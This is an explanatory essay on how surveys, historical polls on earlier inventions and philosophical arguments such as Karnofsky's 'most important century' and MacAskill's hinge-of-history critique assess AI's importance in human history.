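# How experts and the public judge AI's place in human history

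## What the surveys ask and whom they ask

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as writing, programming or diagnosing an illness. Many people who build or write about AI compare its current development to the Industrial Revolution, the printing press or the control of fire, while others expect an important but ordinary technology. Some of the grand claims are hopeful. Messer's *The death of humanity* (2026), published in Fortune magazine, promised "the most magical age in human history". Others are fearful. A month earlier, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported a warning from Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that racing forward at all costs seems absurd to anyone who understands the stakes. Pollsters and academics have tried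 to measure how many people share such views, but their results look inconsistent because they asked different questions of different groups.

The claims are easier to understand given what AI systems were doing by 2026. Companies increasingly run them as agents, which take a goal from a person and work through the steps mostly on their own. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees by August 2026, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Even non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Anthropic is an extreme case, which Wilmers and colleagues study as a possible forerunner of other workplaces. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the most advanced AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says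 the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research itself. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of that work.

### Four questions that sound alike

Pollsters can gauge how important people think AI is by asking how much it has already changed life, a question respondents can answer from memory alone. The polling company Ipsos does this every year in about thirty countries. It asks whether people agree that products and services using AI "have profoundly changed my daily life in the past 3–5 years", according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI).

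Ipsos pairs its statement about the past with a forecast for the next three to five years. In its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), 66% of people agree with the forecast and 54% with the statement about the past. Other surveys use a later date. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes a question on AI's impact on human society by 2040. The date matters because someone who believes that AI will eventually remake the economy may still think fourteen years is too short for it.

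Other survey questions compare AI with a single named technology. In *AI: Major Threat or Just the Next Tech Thing?*, the polling company Gallup asked Americans to compare AI's impact on society with that of the telephone, the computer, the internet, the smartphone and robotics. The answer depends as much on the respondent's opinion of the other technology as on their opinion of AI. A person who thinks smartphones changed rather little can rank AI above them without expecting much of AI.

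The largest claim is that the present is a turning point in all of history. Judging it means comparing AI with farming, writing and the appearance of human beings, and also with whatever comes later. Pollsters seldom ask about this claim directly, though the top level of the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level ranking of inventions by the forecaster Nate Silver, comes close. A person can believe that AI will matter more than the internet without accepting this claim, because AI could do so and still matter far less than farming.

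### Importance and approval

Importance means how large an effect someone expects AI to have, and approval means whether they think that effect is good or bad. A person can expect AI to transform the world and also dread it.

One American survey question measures approval of AI but not how large a change people expect from it. Pew Research Center (2026), a non-partisan research organisation in Washington, has asked US adults since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. Someone who finds chatbots a nuisance and someone who fears human extinction would both be counted in the 52%.

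In April and May 2026, LEAP's organisers asked their panel separately how large AI's effects would be and whether they would be positive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters expected slightly smaller effects than the experts did, but 69.8% of them thought AI's impact on the United States over twenty years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts and 42.0% of the public.

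Gallup, by contrast, asked about novelty and harm in a single question. Respondents could call AI "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements", which people will learn to use for good, or they could call it very different from what came before and a threat to humans and society. Each answer drew 49% of respondents. Neither answer fits people who think AI is unprecedented and welcome, or routine and harmful. Among daily users of generative AI (programs such as ChatGPT that produce text or images), 71% chose "just the latest", compared with 35% of people who never use it. This gap is hard to interpret because the question combines two judgments. Regular use may persuade people that AI is ordinary, or people who like AI may use it more and avoid an answer that mentions harm.

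### One person, three answers

Joan is a hypothetical bookkeeper whose beliefs stay fixed for an afternoon. AI has changed her days very little so far, though it drafts some of her letters. She thinks there is a 40% chance that by 2040 AI will have changed society more than the internet has. She is also 70% sure that historians a few centuries from now will rank AI with farming.

Suppose three pollsters call a woman named Joan. The first asks whether AI has profoundly changed her daily life in the past few years, and she says no. The second asks whether AI will have had a greater effect on society than the internet by 2040. She says no, because she thinks it probably won't. The third asks whether AI is a turning point in human history, and she says yes. Her answers are consistent, but the first suggests that AI has hardly affected her, the second that she is a moderate who expects one more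 big technology, and the third that she believes AI is starting a new age. None of the pollsters has learned whether she is glad about any of it.

The distortion grows when pollsters add up many people's answers. If a thousand Joans answered, the three polls would show 0%, 0% and 100% agreement, even though each Joan had serious doubts about her second and third answers. Forecasting surveys avoid this by asking for probabilities, and would have recorded her 40% and 70%. But few people have such numbers in mind, and O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that demanding a probability reveals very little about the variety of opinion and uncertainty among respondents.

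### General-purpose technology and AGI

The term "general-purpose technology" recurs in the questions and in arguments over the answers. It means a technology, such as steam power or electricity, that people use across most of the economy and that prompts further inventions. Calling AI a general-purpose technology is a strong claim, but a much weaker one than calling it a turning point in all of history, because the term already covers several earlier technologies.

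Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. A system could meet this definition before the economy had made any use of it. Transformative AI, by contrast, is any AI whose effects match or exceed those of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

Survey designers define AGI differently enough to move the answers by years. In the LEAP survey of spring 2026, AGI meant a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, and then the year in which they expected that agreement.

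AI Impacts, a research organisation that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses the term "high-level machine intelligence". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes this as a machine that can outperform a human on every possible task. That includes plumbing and surgery, which the LEAP definition leaves out, and the description mentions no price limit. A date predicted for one of these machines therefore can't be used as a prediction for the other.

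### What each group is in a position to know

Academics who want expert opinion usually survey people who have published AI research. These researchers know how current systems work and where they fail, but whether that equips them to predict AI's effects on society is disputed. O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys that treat researchers as having privileged access to the future, citing work in the sociology of technology according to which those closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, told Scientific American that most people who answer such surveys are probably not analysing the risks carefully. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, replied that it is still important to know whether most researchers think the danger is real. Her reply justifies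 counting researchers' opinions but gives less support to using the count as a forecast.

In surveys reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 91% of responding Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Among the staff, 59% said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Staff of AI companies work with the newest tools all day, so they may expect more because they have seen more of what AI can do. But they also chose to join a company founded on high expectations of AI, and they stand to gain if those expectations come true. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology while holding a financial or political stake in it. The percentages alone do not show whether experience, self-selection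 or self-interest explains the gap.

Economists know how slowly some earlier inventions affected wages and output, but they have no special insight into what next year's models will do. LEAP's expert group includes economists, AI scientists, people from industry and policy researchers, so the "experts" in its results are a different group from the "AI researchers" in the AI Impacts surveys. Superforecasters earned their name by accurately predicting events that were settled fairly soon, many of them geopolitical. No one, including them, can have a track record of predicting whether a new technology will matter as much as farming.

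Members of the public know best whether AI has changed their own lives, but on the larger questions most of them depend on what they read and hear. Even so, ignorance doesn't explain every difference between their views and those of experts. When O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers they surveyed with respondents to an earlier survey of the British public, both groups picked the same three leading harms from a list: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

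### How pollsters find people

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center, for example, draws random residential addresses across the United States and invites people who live there to join a panel that regularly takes its surveys. Random selection makes chance error easy to calculate. For a percentage near 50, the margin of error in percentage points is about 98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents. That gives 1.7 for the 3,488 adults Pew surveyed in June 2026. Pew reports 1.8 because weighting, which adjusts the answers to match the make-up of the population, adds a little error.

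Most online polls use a cheaper method, in which the pollster recruits volunteers through advertisements, reward schemes or sign-up pages and then weights their answers. These volunteers are an opt-in sample, and the square-root formula is much less informative about the accuracy of such a sample, however big it is. In late 2025 Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans through YouGov, whose online panel members sign themselves up. The formula would put the margin of error at 0.4 points, but that figure doesn't account for any differences between people who join such panels and people who do not.

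In 2021 Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to three samples of each kind, with about 5,000 adults in each, and checked the answers on 28 subjects against official statistics. Its report, *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, put the average error at 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Much of the extra error in the opt-in samples seemed to come from people who click "yes" to everything. In those samples, 8% of respondents said yes to at least ten of sixteen yes-or-no items, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability panels. Some pollsters now try to screen these people out. In an October 2026 survey of AI use, described in *Polling on AI usage* (2026), the research group Epoch AI listed an AI service that does not exist, and Ipsos, which ran the fieldwork, removed anyone who selected it.

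Random selection doesn't guarantee accuracy either. All three of Pew's probability panels overstated turnout at the 2020 election by eight or nine points, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point of it. Most people whom a pollster selects never take part, and nobody knows in advance who will. Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that the industry should stop treating a probability sample as proof of accuracy. They work for Verasight, a firm that runs both probability and opt-in surveys. Pew could measure error because official figures exist for things like voting and health, but none exists for the share of Americans who think AI will outdo the internet. In Pew Research Center's *Methods 101*, its methodologist Andrew Mercer says it remains uncertain how accurate opt-in polls are on some subjects, including attitudes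 to science and technology.

Surveys of experts are harder to make representative, because no census of AI experts exists. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* drew its experts from a list of authors and presenters at 21 conferences and received 1,013 responses in 2024. Pew did not weight these responses and cautioned that the results represent only the people who replied. O'Donovan and colleagues collected the names of 165,226 people who had written AI papers and invited 99,516 of them in the summer of 2024. The 7.6% response rate they report matches the number who began the questionnaire, but the 4,260 responses they analysed come to about 4% of the people invited.

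A low response rate distorts a survey's results mainly when people's views on the subject affect whether they respond. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to its 2023 survey, and 2,778 responded. Dietterich declined after reading questions that he thought took the viewpoint of people who fear catastrophe. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally does not answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people and people eager to be heard.

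In canvassing, the organiser invites whichever experts seem interesting, or lets people volunteer, without trying to represent a defined group. The percentages therefore describe only the people who responded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard discussion, shows how far a self-selected group's answers can differ from a broader group's. Before the event, the median answer (the middle one when ranked) put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 40–60%. AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023 had a median of 5%. The audience's choice to attend probably accounts for much of the difference, though the audience survey also changed the wording slightly, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and took place more than two years later.

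Pew followed its survey with 30 long interviews with experts, too few to yield percentages but enough to draw out their reasons. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic had an AI system interview volunteers among Claude's users, in 159 countries and 70 languages. Despite its size, the study covers only people who already use one company's product and agreed to be interviewed. Hope and alarm mostly occurred together in the same person, a mix that multiple-choice questions tend to obscure. One Israeli lawyer, for example, saves time by having AI review contracts but worries about losing the ability to read them alone.

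## How people judged earlier inventions, 1947 to 2014

Long before AI was a likely answer, the American pollster Gallup asked adults what they thought was the greatest invention ever made. It put this open-ended question to 2,791 people in January 1947 and to another 1,002 in June 2005. *Electricity Retains Power as Greatest Invention* (Winseman, 2005) compares the two sets of answers.

| Invention | 1947 | 2005 |
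|---|---|---|
| Electricity, electric light or appliances | 29% | 21% |
| Atomic bomb | 17% | under 0.5% |
| Radio | 12% | under 0.5% |
| Wheel | 6% | 7% |
| Telephone | 4% | 6% |
| Car | 4% | 13% |
| Computer | – | 11% |
| Internet | – | 3% |

YouGov (2014) put the question to 1,000 adults in February, and electricity, together with the light bulb, again came first. Younger adults named the internet about as often as electricity, while older people were more likely to name the wheel.

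Below first place, the ranking changed a lot between 1947 and 2005. Radio almost vanished from it, though Americans still valued the invention. In Pew Research Center's *1999 Millennium Survey* (1999), 96% called radio a change for the better, the highest score of the seventeen developments on the list. By then television and the internet did much of what radio had done in 1947, so radio probably no longer came to mind. The atomic bomb took second place in 1947, when Hiroshima was only seventeen months past and still fresh in people's minds. The car's share tripled after 1947, even though it was already an old and common invention by then.

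The wording and timing of the question matter too. In late 1999 National Public Radio, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard's Kennedy School asked Americans for the one or two most significant technological developments of the twentieth century. *Enthusiasm and Concern* (Winner, 2000) reports that 65% named the computer and 33% the car. Less than six years later, Gallup's figures for the two were 11% and 13%. Unlike Gallup's question, the 1999 one excluded the wheel and everything else from before 1900, allowed a second answer, and came at the height of the dot-com boom.

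"Greatest" is also ambiguous because it can mean having the largest effect or the best one. In 1947, 17% of Americans called the atomic bomb the greatest invention, while 29% named it as the one they wished nobody had made. Nearly half could not think of any invention they regretted. In 2014, YouGov found that nuclear weapons were still the most commonly regretted invention, at 22%, followed by guns and telephones (mostly mobile phones) at 10% each. The computer and the internet were at 3% each, and only a third of respondents could not think of anything they regretted.

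### Atomic energy after 1945

These rankings mostly judge technologies that people had lived with for years, while polls on atomic energy show what people thought of a technology as it arrived. Gallup first asked whether the development of the atomic bomb was a good or a bad thing in late August 1945, about two weeks after the bombings and just after Japan's emperor announced the surrender. Of those polled, 69% said good and 17% said bad. According to a later Gallup account, George Gallup wrote the next month that the public credited the bomb with shortening the war and saw it as a first step towards putting atomic energy to good use.

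Gallup asked this question for half a century, which is very unusual. Moore's *Nuclear Tests By India And Pakistan Have Little Effect On Public Opinion* reports that the share saying "good" fell to 55% in 1947, recovered to 59% in 1949 and stood at 36% in 1998, when 61% said "bad". The question measured approval of the bomb, not how important people thought it was.

In other early polls, people made predictions, some of which were fairly accurate. *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1946) collected results from the last three months of 1945. About 66% of Americans thought another country would build an atomic bomb within about five years without American help, and the most common guess was Russia, at 40%. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Two-thirds also rejected the idea that the bomb had made all other armed forces useless.

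Some of the forecasts cannot be marked right or wrong. In December 1945, 59% saw a very real danger of an atomic attack on the United States within 25 years. No attack came, but that does not prove the danger was not real.

The public most clearly overestimated the prospects for a defence against the atomic bomb. In the summer of 1946, interviewers working for a committee of social scientists questioned Americans at length about the bomb (Eberhart, 1947). Well over a third of respondents believed that the United States would work out a defence before any other country could make the bomb. A quarter said there was no defence, and a third had no opinion. Even respondents who were fairly well informed about world affairs often shared the optimists' belief. The optimists reasoned that if scientists could invent the bomb, they could also invent a defence against it, although that was a different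 and harder problem. By 1949 the Soviet Union had a bomb and the United States had no such defence.

These polls give less support to the usual story that everyone expected miracles from atomic power. When Canadians were asked in October 1945 whether atomic energy would supply power for industry and other things within ten years, 37% said yes, 24% said no and 39% were undecided. The Soviet Union connected a small nuclear power station to its grid in 1954 and Britain opened a much larger one in 1956, so the people who said yes were roughly right about the date.

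Hopes that atomic power would greatly change life fared worse. Winner recalls that nuclear energy was promised as a "revolution" in the 1950s, and points out that by 1999 only 11% placed it among the century's most significant technologies. But the polls of 1945 and 1946 don't show how many ordinary people held the grander hopes, and promoters may have held them more strongly than the public.

Americans were awed by the bomb but not very worried about it. Eberhart found that 98% had heard of it and almost everyone thought it enormously destructive, yet half said they were not worried at all. Few of the unworried thought the bomb was harmless. Most said that worrying would not help, that the problem belonged to the government or the scientists, or that they were busy. One man in the building business, for example, said his trade was too complicated to leave him time to think about the bomb.

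Many people also held inconsistent beliefs. They expected other countries to have the atomic bomb soon, but when asked about handing control of it to the United Nations, they argued as if the American monopoly would last. A poll that recorded only one of these answers would mislead readers about what these people expected.

### The internet in the 1990s

The internet drew less public attention at first. According to *Five facts about what people think about the 'Information Superhighway'*, an April 1994 Harris poll found that only 34% of American adults had seen, heard or read anything about the "Information Superhighway", then the fashionable name for the coming networks.

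A year later the Times Mirror Center, which soon became the Pew Research Center, interviewed 3,603 adults about computers, plus an extra sample of people who went online. *Technology in the American Household* (1995) reported that only 32% of people who went online said they would miss it "a lot" if they no longer could. Among people with CD-ROM drives, which read discs holding things like encyclopedias and games, 40% said they would miss the drive a lot. So did 58% of newspaper readers about their newspapers and 63% of home computer users about their computers. Only 3% of Americans had ever used the World Wide Web, and 8% of online users had bought something online in the previous month.

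This is a fair example of underestimation, although nobody had asked these people to forecast anything. They were describing the internet of June 1995, which was slow and had few shops, and their answers were probably accurate as a description. Reading them as a forecast would lead to the mistaken conclusion that the CD-ROM had the better future. Ipsos's statement about whether AI has already changed people's daily lives is easy to misread in the same way.

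By 1995, e-mail had changed behaviour, though only in a small group. Most online users sent or received it at least once a week, and 59% of those who used it for personal reasons said they were in touch with family and friends more often because of it.

By December 1998, 42% of adults went online, three times the share in June 1995. Most of the rest worried little about missing out on something. When Pew Research Center's *1998 Technology Survey* (1998) asked them, 57% said they worried "not at all" and another 22% said "not very much".

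The same survey repeated the question about missing the internet, and the share of users who would miss it a lot had risen only from 32% to 38% in three and a half years. But 46% of the users in 1998 had first gone online within roughly the past year. If these newcomers were less attached to the internet than longer-term users, the overall share could have stayed nearly flat even as each user came to depend on it more. A poll of AI users during a period of rapid growth could understate growing dependence for the same reason.

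By 1999 most people approved of the internet, but few considered it one of the century's great achievements. In Pew's millennium survey, 69% called it a change for the better and 18% a change for the worse. Pew had also asked the same half of the sample to name America's greatest achievement of the twentieth century. Space exploration came up in 18% of answers and the internet in 1%. Some of that gap is reasonable, since most users had come online only in the last few years of the century.

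### Why electricity took forty years

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford University, gave the best-known explanation of why a technology can look unimpressive for so long. In the late 1980s, economists were puzzled that computers were improving fast while productivity grew slowly. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David compared the computer with the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current from motion, and argued that economists needed to look at a much longer stretch of history.

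According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. At the turn of the century, steam engines still supplied about 80% of the power for machines in American factories. Only 3% of homes had electric light, a figure the newsletter *Faster, Please!* takes from David's 1990 paper. According to History News Network's summary of that paper, a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

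The reason was how factories worked. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If a shaft or the engine broke, a room or the entire factory stopped.

In the first electric factories, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and left the shafts and belts in place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old machinery. The switch could save money where water power or cheap coal was some distance away, because wires carried power more easily than cables or belts, but it hardly changed how people made cloth.

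Factories next divided their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. This wasted less power on turning idle shafts and let a factory run one group without the others. The shafts disappeared only with "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor. According to David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, factories could then be light, single-storey buildings, because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafting. Managers could also arrange machines in the order in which materials moved through the plant, and could alter one department without shutting down the rest.

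Few owners wanted to pay for this while their old factories still worked. Electricity from the public supply was also expensive until its real price fell substantially during the First World War. The change came quickly in the 1920s, when investment was plentiful and companies were building new plants. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

An economist who judged electric motors by productivity in 1919 would have badly underestimated them. After almost four decades of electric motors, factories were getting less out of their equipment than before. On the estimates that Devine uses, output per unit of capital (buildings, machines and stocks) in American manufacturing fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about 50% in the next ten years. Output per hour of work rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, and by 72% in the following decade.

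David and Wright give the labour market about as much weight as electricity in explaining the surge. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the war, and laws of the early 1920s kept it from resuming. Industrial wages rose by 50 to 70% relative to general prices, and employers became choosier and tried to keep experienced workers. The changes in factories and in the labour market reinforced each other, so the electric motor can't be credited with the whole 72%.

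Electricity has ranked first in the polls since Gallup first asked its question in 1947. By then the electric factory was a generation old, and respondents could see the finished result around them. Electricity's lead therefore shows that people can recognise a great invention afterwards. Nobody polled Americans in 1900, so it is unknown whether they could have recognised electricity's importance as it arrived.

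People who expect much from a new technology often cite the dynamo when its measured effects are disappointing. Some sceptics answered that the spread of electricity has little in common with the spread of computers, and David tried to rebut them with further evidence in a later paper. Even if the two cases are alike, the comparison has a more basic problem. David chose the dynamo because it eventually succeeded, but many inventions that never amounted to much also had small effects in their first twenty years. If slow starts are about as common among failures as among successes, an observer can't use a slow start to predict whether an invention will succeed. The dynamo is a good reply to someone who says that a technology must be minor because productivity hasn't moved, but it gives no reason to think that productivity will move later.

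David and Wright worried that the concept of a general-purpose technology "may be getting out of hand", because other scholars' published lists had grown to include lasers, the internet and even the factory system.

### Missing failures and missing questions

Knowing how far to trust people's views of a new technology requires knowing how often such views turned out to be right. The greatest-invention polls can't show this, because they list only inventions that succeeded. Nobody in 2005 named a machine that newspapers were excited about in 1947 but that later disappeared. Measuring how often people were right would require a list of everything they once called revolutionary, whatever became of it, and no pollster kept one.

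Collections of successful predictions have the same weakness. Axios' *Prognosticating in 1999* (2026) notes that Americans whom Pew surveyed in 1999 correctly expected a Black president, civilian travel to space and a warming planet within fifty years. These examples show that the public is not always wrong about the future, but without the predictions that failed, they don't show how often it is right.

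Answers to the same question from a technology's early years and from its maturity would also help. Gallup's series on the atomic bomb comes closest, but it measures approval. For the internet, the Center for the Digital Future's *Does the Internet make the world a better place?* describes an attempt to start a long series in 1999. The original question asked whether "new communications technologies such as internet, pagers, and cell phones" had made the world better or worse. The researchers later had to change the wording, presumably because the reference to pagers had become dated.

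So these polls offer no standard way to correct what people now say about AI. Americans expected too much of science when they counted on a defence against the atomic bomb, while internet users in 1995 gave little hint of how much they would come to depend on the internet. Nobody measured whether people expect too much more often than they expect too little. Pollsters could still find out for AI if they repeat the 2025 and 2026 questions in twenty years with the same wording.

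## The argument over whether our own time is special

A few philosophers, funders and bloggers have argued directly about whether we live at a turning point in history, which polls can't settle because they only measure how many people think so. Much of what they say about AI goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper in which the British statistician I. J. Good described a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.

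### From the last invention to transformative AI

Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good's machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes this condition, but organism.earth's collection of Good's quotations omits it.

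The reasoning works only if each improvement makes the next one easier, or at least not much harder. Otherwise the explosion would slow down and stop. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but this counts more against his timing than against his reasoning about what such a machine could do.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority and needed a definition of the AI it had in mind. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called it transformative AI and set the bar at the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Because this leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which a system can meet in any of three ways:

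- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop another technology that causes such a transition.
- It could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016, or more than half of all wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It could itself drive the transition, for example as a very advanced form of surveillance or as autonomous weapons.

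A system could therefore count as transformative without being AGI. An AI that was excellent at chemistry but useless at everything else might qualify if its work in chemistry changed the world enough.

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He was only moderately sure of that figure, but highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. He distrusted the existing surveys of AI researchers because he thought most of the answers were given with little thought. He put more weight on long conversations with three young researchers who were friends of his, though he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. One of them, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic.

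Muehlhauser (2019) writes in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people misunderstood the organization's definition, which compares AI's impact to that of the Industrial Revolution. They had heard businesspeople talk about a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the Industrial Revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. Survey respondents who compare AI to the Industrial Revolution may also have a smaller change in mind, and some probably mean only that many people will have to change jobs.

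### Karnofsky's "most important century"

Karnofsky made a larger claim in 2021 in a series of essays on his blog, Cold Takes. As Karnofsky (2021) summarises it in *The "most important century" blog post series*, the argument has roughly these steps:

1. Technology could eventually allow a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy and lasts a very long time. It could be wonderful, terrible or anything in between.
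2. AI that automates science and invention would bring that future much sooner than most people imagine.
3. People will probably develop such AI this century.
4. People alive at the time can influence how it turns out.

Therefore, this could be the most important century ever for humanity.

The second step depends on a theory of economic growth. Karnofsky argues that for most of history, more food allowed more people, who had more ideas, which produced more food. This feedback loop broke about two centuries ago, when richer societies stopped turning their extra resources into extra people. AI systems that produce ideas could restore it, since a richer economy could build more of them. In standard growth models, fully automating innovation would send productivity towards infinity within the century. No real economy can do that, so the models at most suggest very fast growth until something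 else runs short.

Karnofsky bases the third step of his argument on estimates of computing power and a survey of AI researchers. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he puts the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. If it arrives, he sees at least an even chance that human beings as we know them will soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he sees at least an even chance that whatever replaces them will be able to build a stable civilisation across the galaxy.

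Multiplying these gives a probability of about one in three that human predominance ends this century and one in six for the galactic outcome. In *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, Karnofsky writes that the first outcome could make this century the most important for humanity, because it is the best chance people will have to shape what comes after them. The second could make it the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy, if the values of whoever is in charge become fixed for billions of years.

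The critical essay *The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's most important century* argues that Karnofsky's claims are vague and seem to shift. This criticism is partly fair. Karnofsky says he chose the phrase "most important century" largely as a wake-up call, and that he would still think the series "importantly right" if something even more remarkable happened five billion years from now. Someone could also accept that AI will transform this century but deny that it is the most important one, because a later century might bring a larger change.

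### The hinge of history

The English philosopher Derek Parfit had already made a similarly large claim without relying on AI. He wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought that people were gaining the power to transform their surroundings and themselves, and that if they used it wisely for a few centuries, their descendants could spread through the galaxy.

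Parfit asserted this in his books without setting out the arguments for or against it. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, MacAskill (2020) tried to supply them and concluded that the claim, as he defined it, is quite unlikely to be true. He is a philosopher at Oxford and a leading advocate of longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future matter most. Many fellow longtermists disagreed. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) had the impression that many longtermists he knew would give the claim a probability above 30%.

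MacAskill measures a time's influence in an unusual way, as the good a person could expect to do by spending a given sum directly at that time instead of investing it. He wanted to know whether altruists should spend their money now or save it for people in later centuries. At a real return of 5% a year, savings grow 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending now makes sense only if the present offers exceptional opportunities.

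He starts with the prior, the probability to give a claim before looking at the specific evidence for it. A person who knows nothing about their place in a group should assume they are a random member of it. If humanity settles even a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, a trillion trillion people may still be to come. The chance that any given person alive today is among the million most influential of them is then one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the chance is one in 100 million, about the same as winning a lottery.

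A tiny prior doesn't rule out a claim by itself. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, yet people rightly believe what they see when someone deals one. But if the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, a sensible observer suspects that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill calls such results "fishy". When people conclude that they are among the most influential human beings who will ever live, he thinks they are more likely to have made a mistake in their reasoning than to be right.

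He also asks how strong the evidence would have to be. A Bayes factor measures how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A medical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and statisticians regard 100 as decisive. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten would take a Bayes factor of about 10 million. The case for a hinge consists of informal arguments about things that haven't happened yet, and MacAskill sees no reason to give those much more weight than one good trial.

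benarmus, in *An Embarrassing Confession*, an essay by a history student, objects that people who reasoned this way could never conclude that they were living through a real hinge. In principle they could, given strong enough evidence. In practice the objection has some force, because the case for an event that hasn't happened yet will usually consist of informal arguments. By the time anyone has data, the chance to influence the event may be gone.

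MacAskill's other main argument is based on the growth of knowledge over time. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural, and could have done nothing to stop an asteroid. Such a person would have done more good by passing money on to the present than by spending it. If knowledge keeps growing, people in 2200 will likewise be better placed to do good than people today.

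### How low should the prior be?

Mogensen (2022), a colleague at MacAskill's institute, made the strongest reply to the tiny prior in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*. The paper points out that MacAskill's calculation assumes humanity will survive and fill the galaxy, but Parfit thought the present was a hinge partly because humanity might not survive. If the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, a random person has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential. If there is a 10% chance that they are the last, the prior must be at least a tenth of that figure, or 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure.

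The error comes from dividing by the average number of future people. The right method is to work out the probability in each possible future and then average those probabilities. The methods give different results because a few futures with enormous populations dominate the average population, while short futures contribute most to the average probability.

Mogensen also doubts the argument from trends, which includes the claim that people today are more influential than anyone before them. By MacAskill's own method, that claim should also start with a low prior.

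MacAskill concedes that the present is unusual. Everyone still lives on one planet, within easy reach of everyone else. The economy is also growing at a rate that can't last. If it grew 2% a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10^19 times today's entire economic output for every atom in the galaxy. If there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, MacAskill says, people should assign at least a 10% probability to living in the most influential 10,000 years. He doubts that this argument singles out the present century over the next few dozen.

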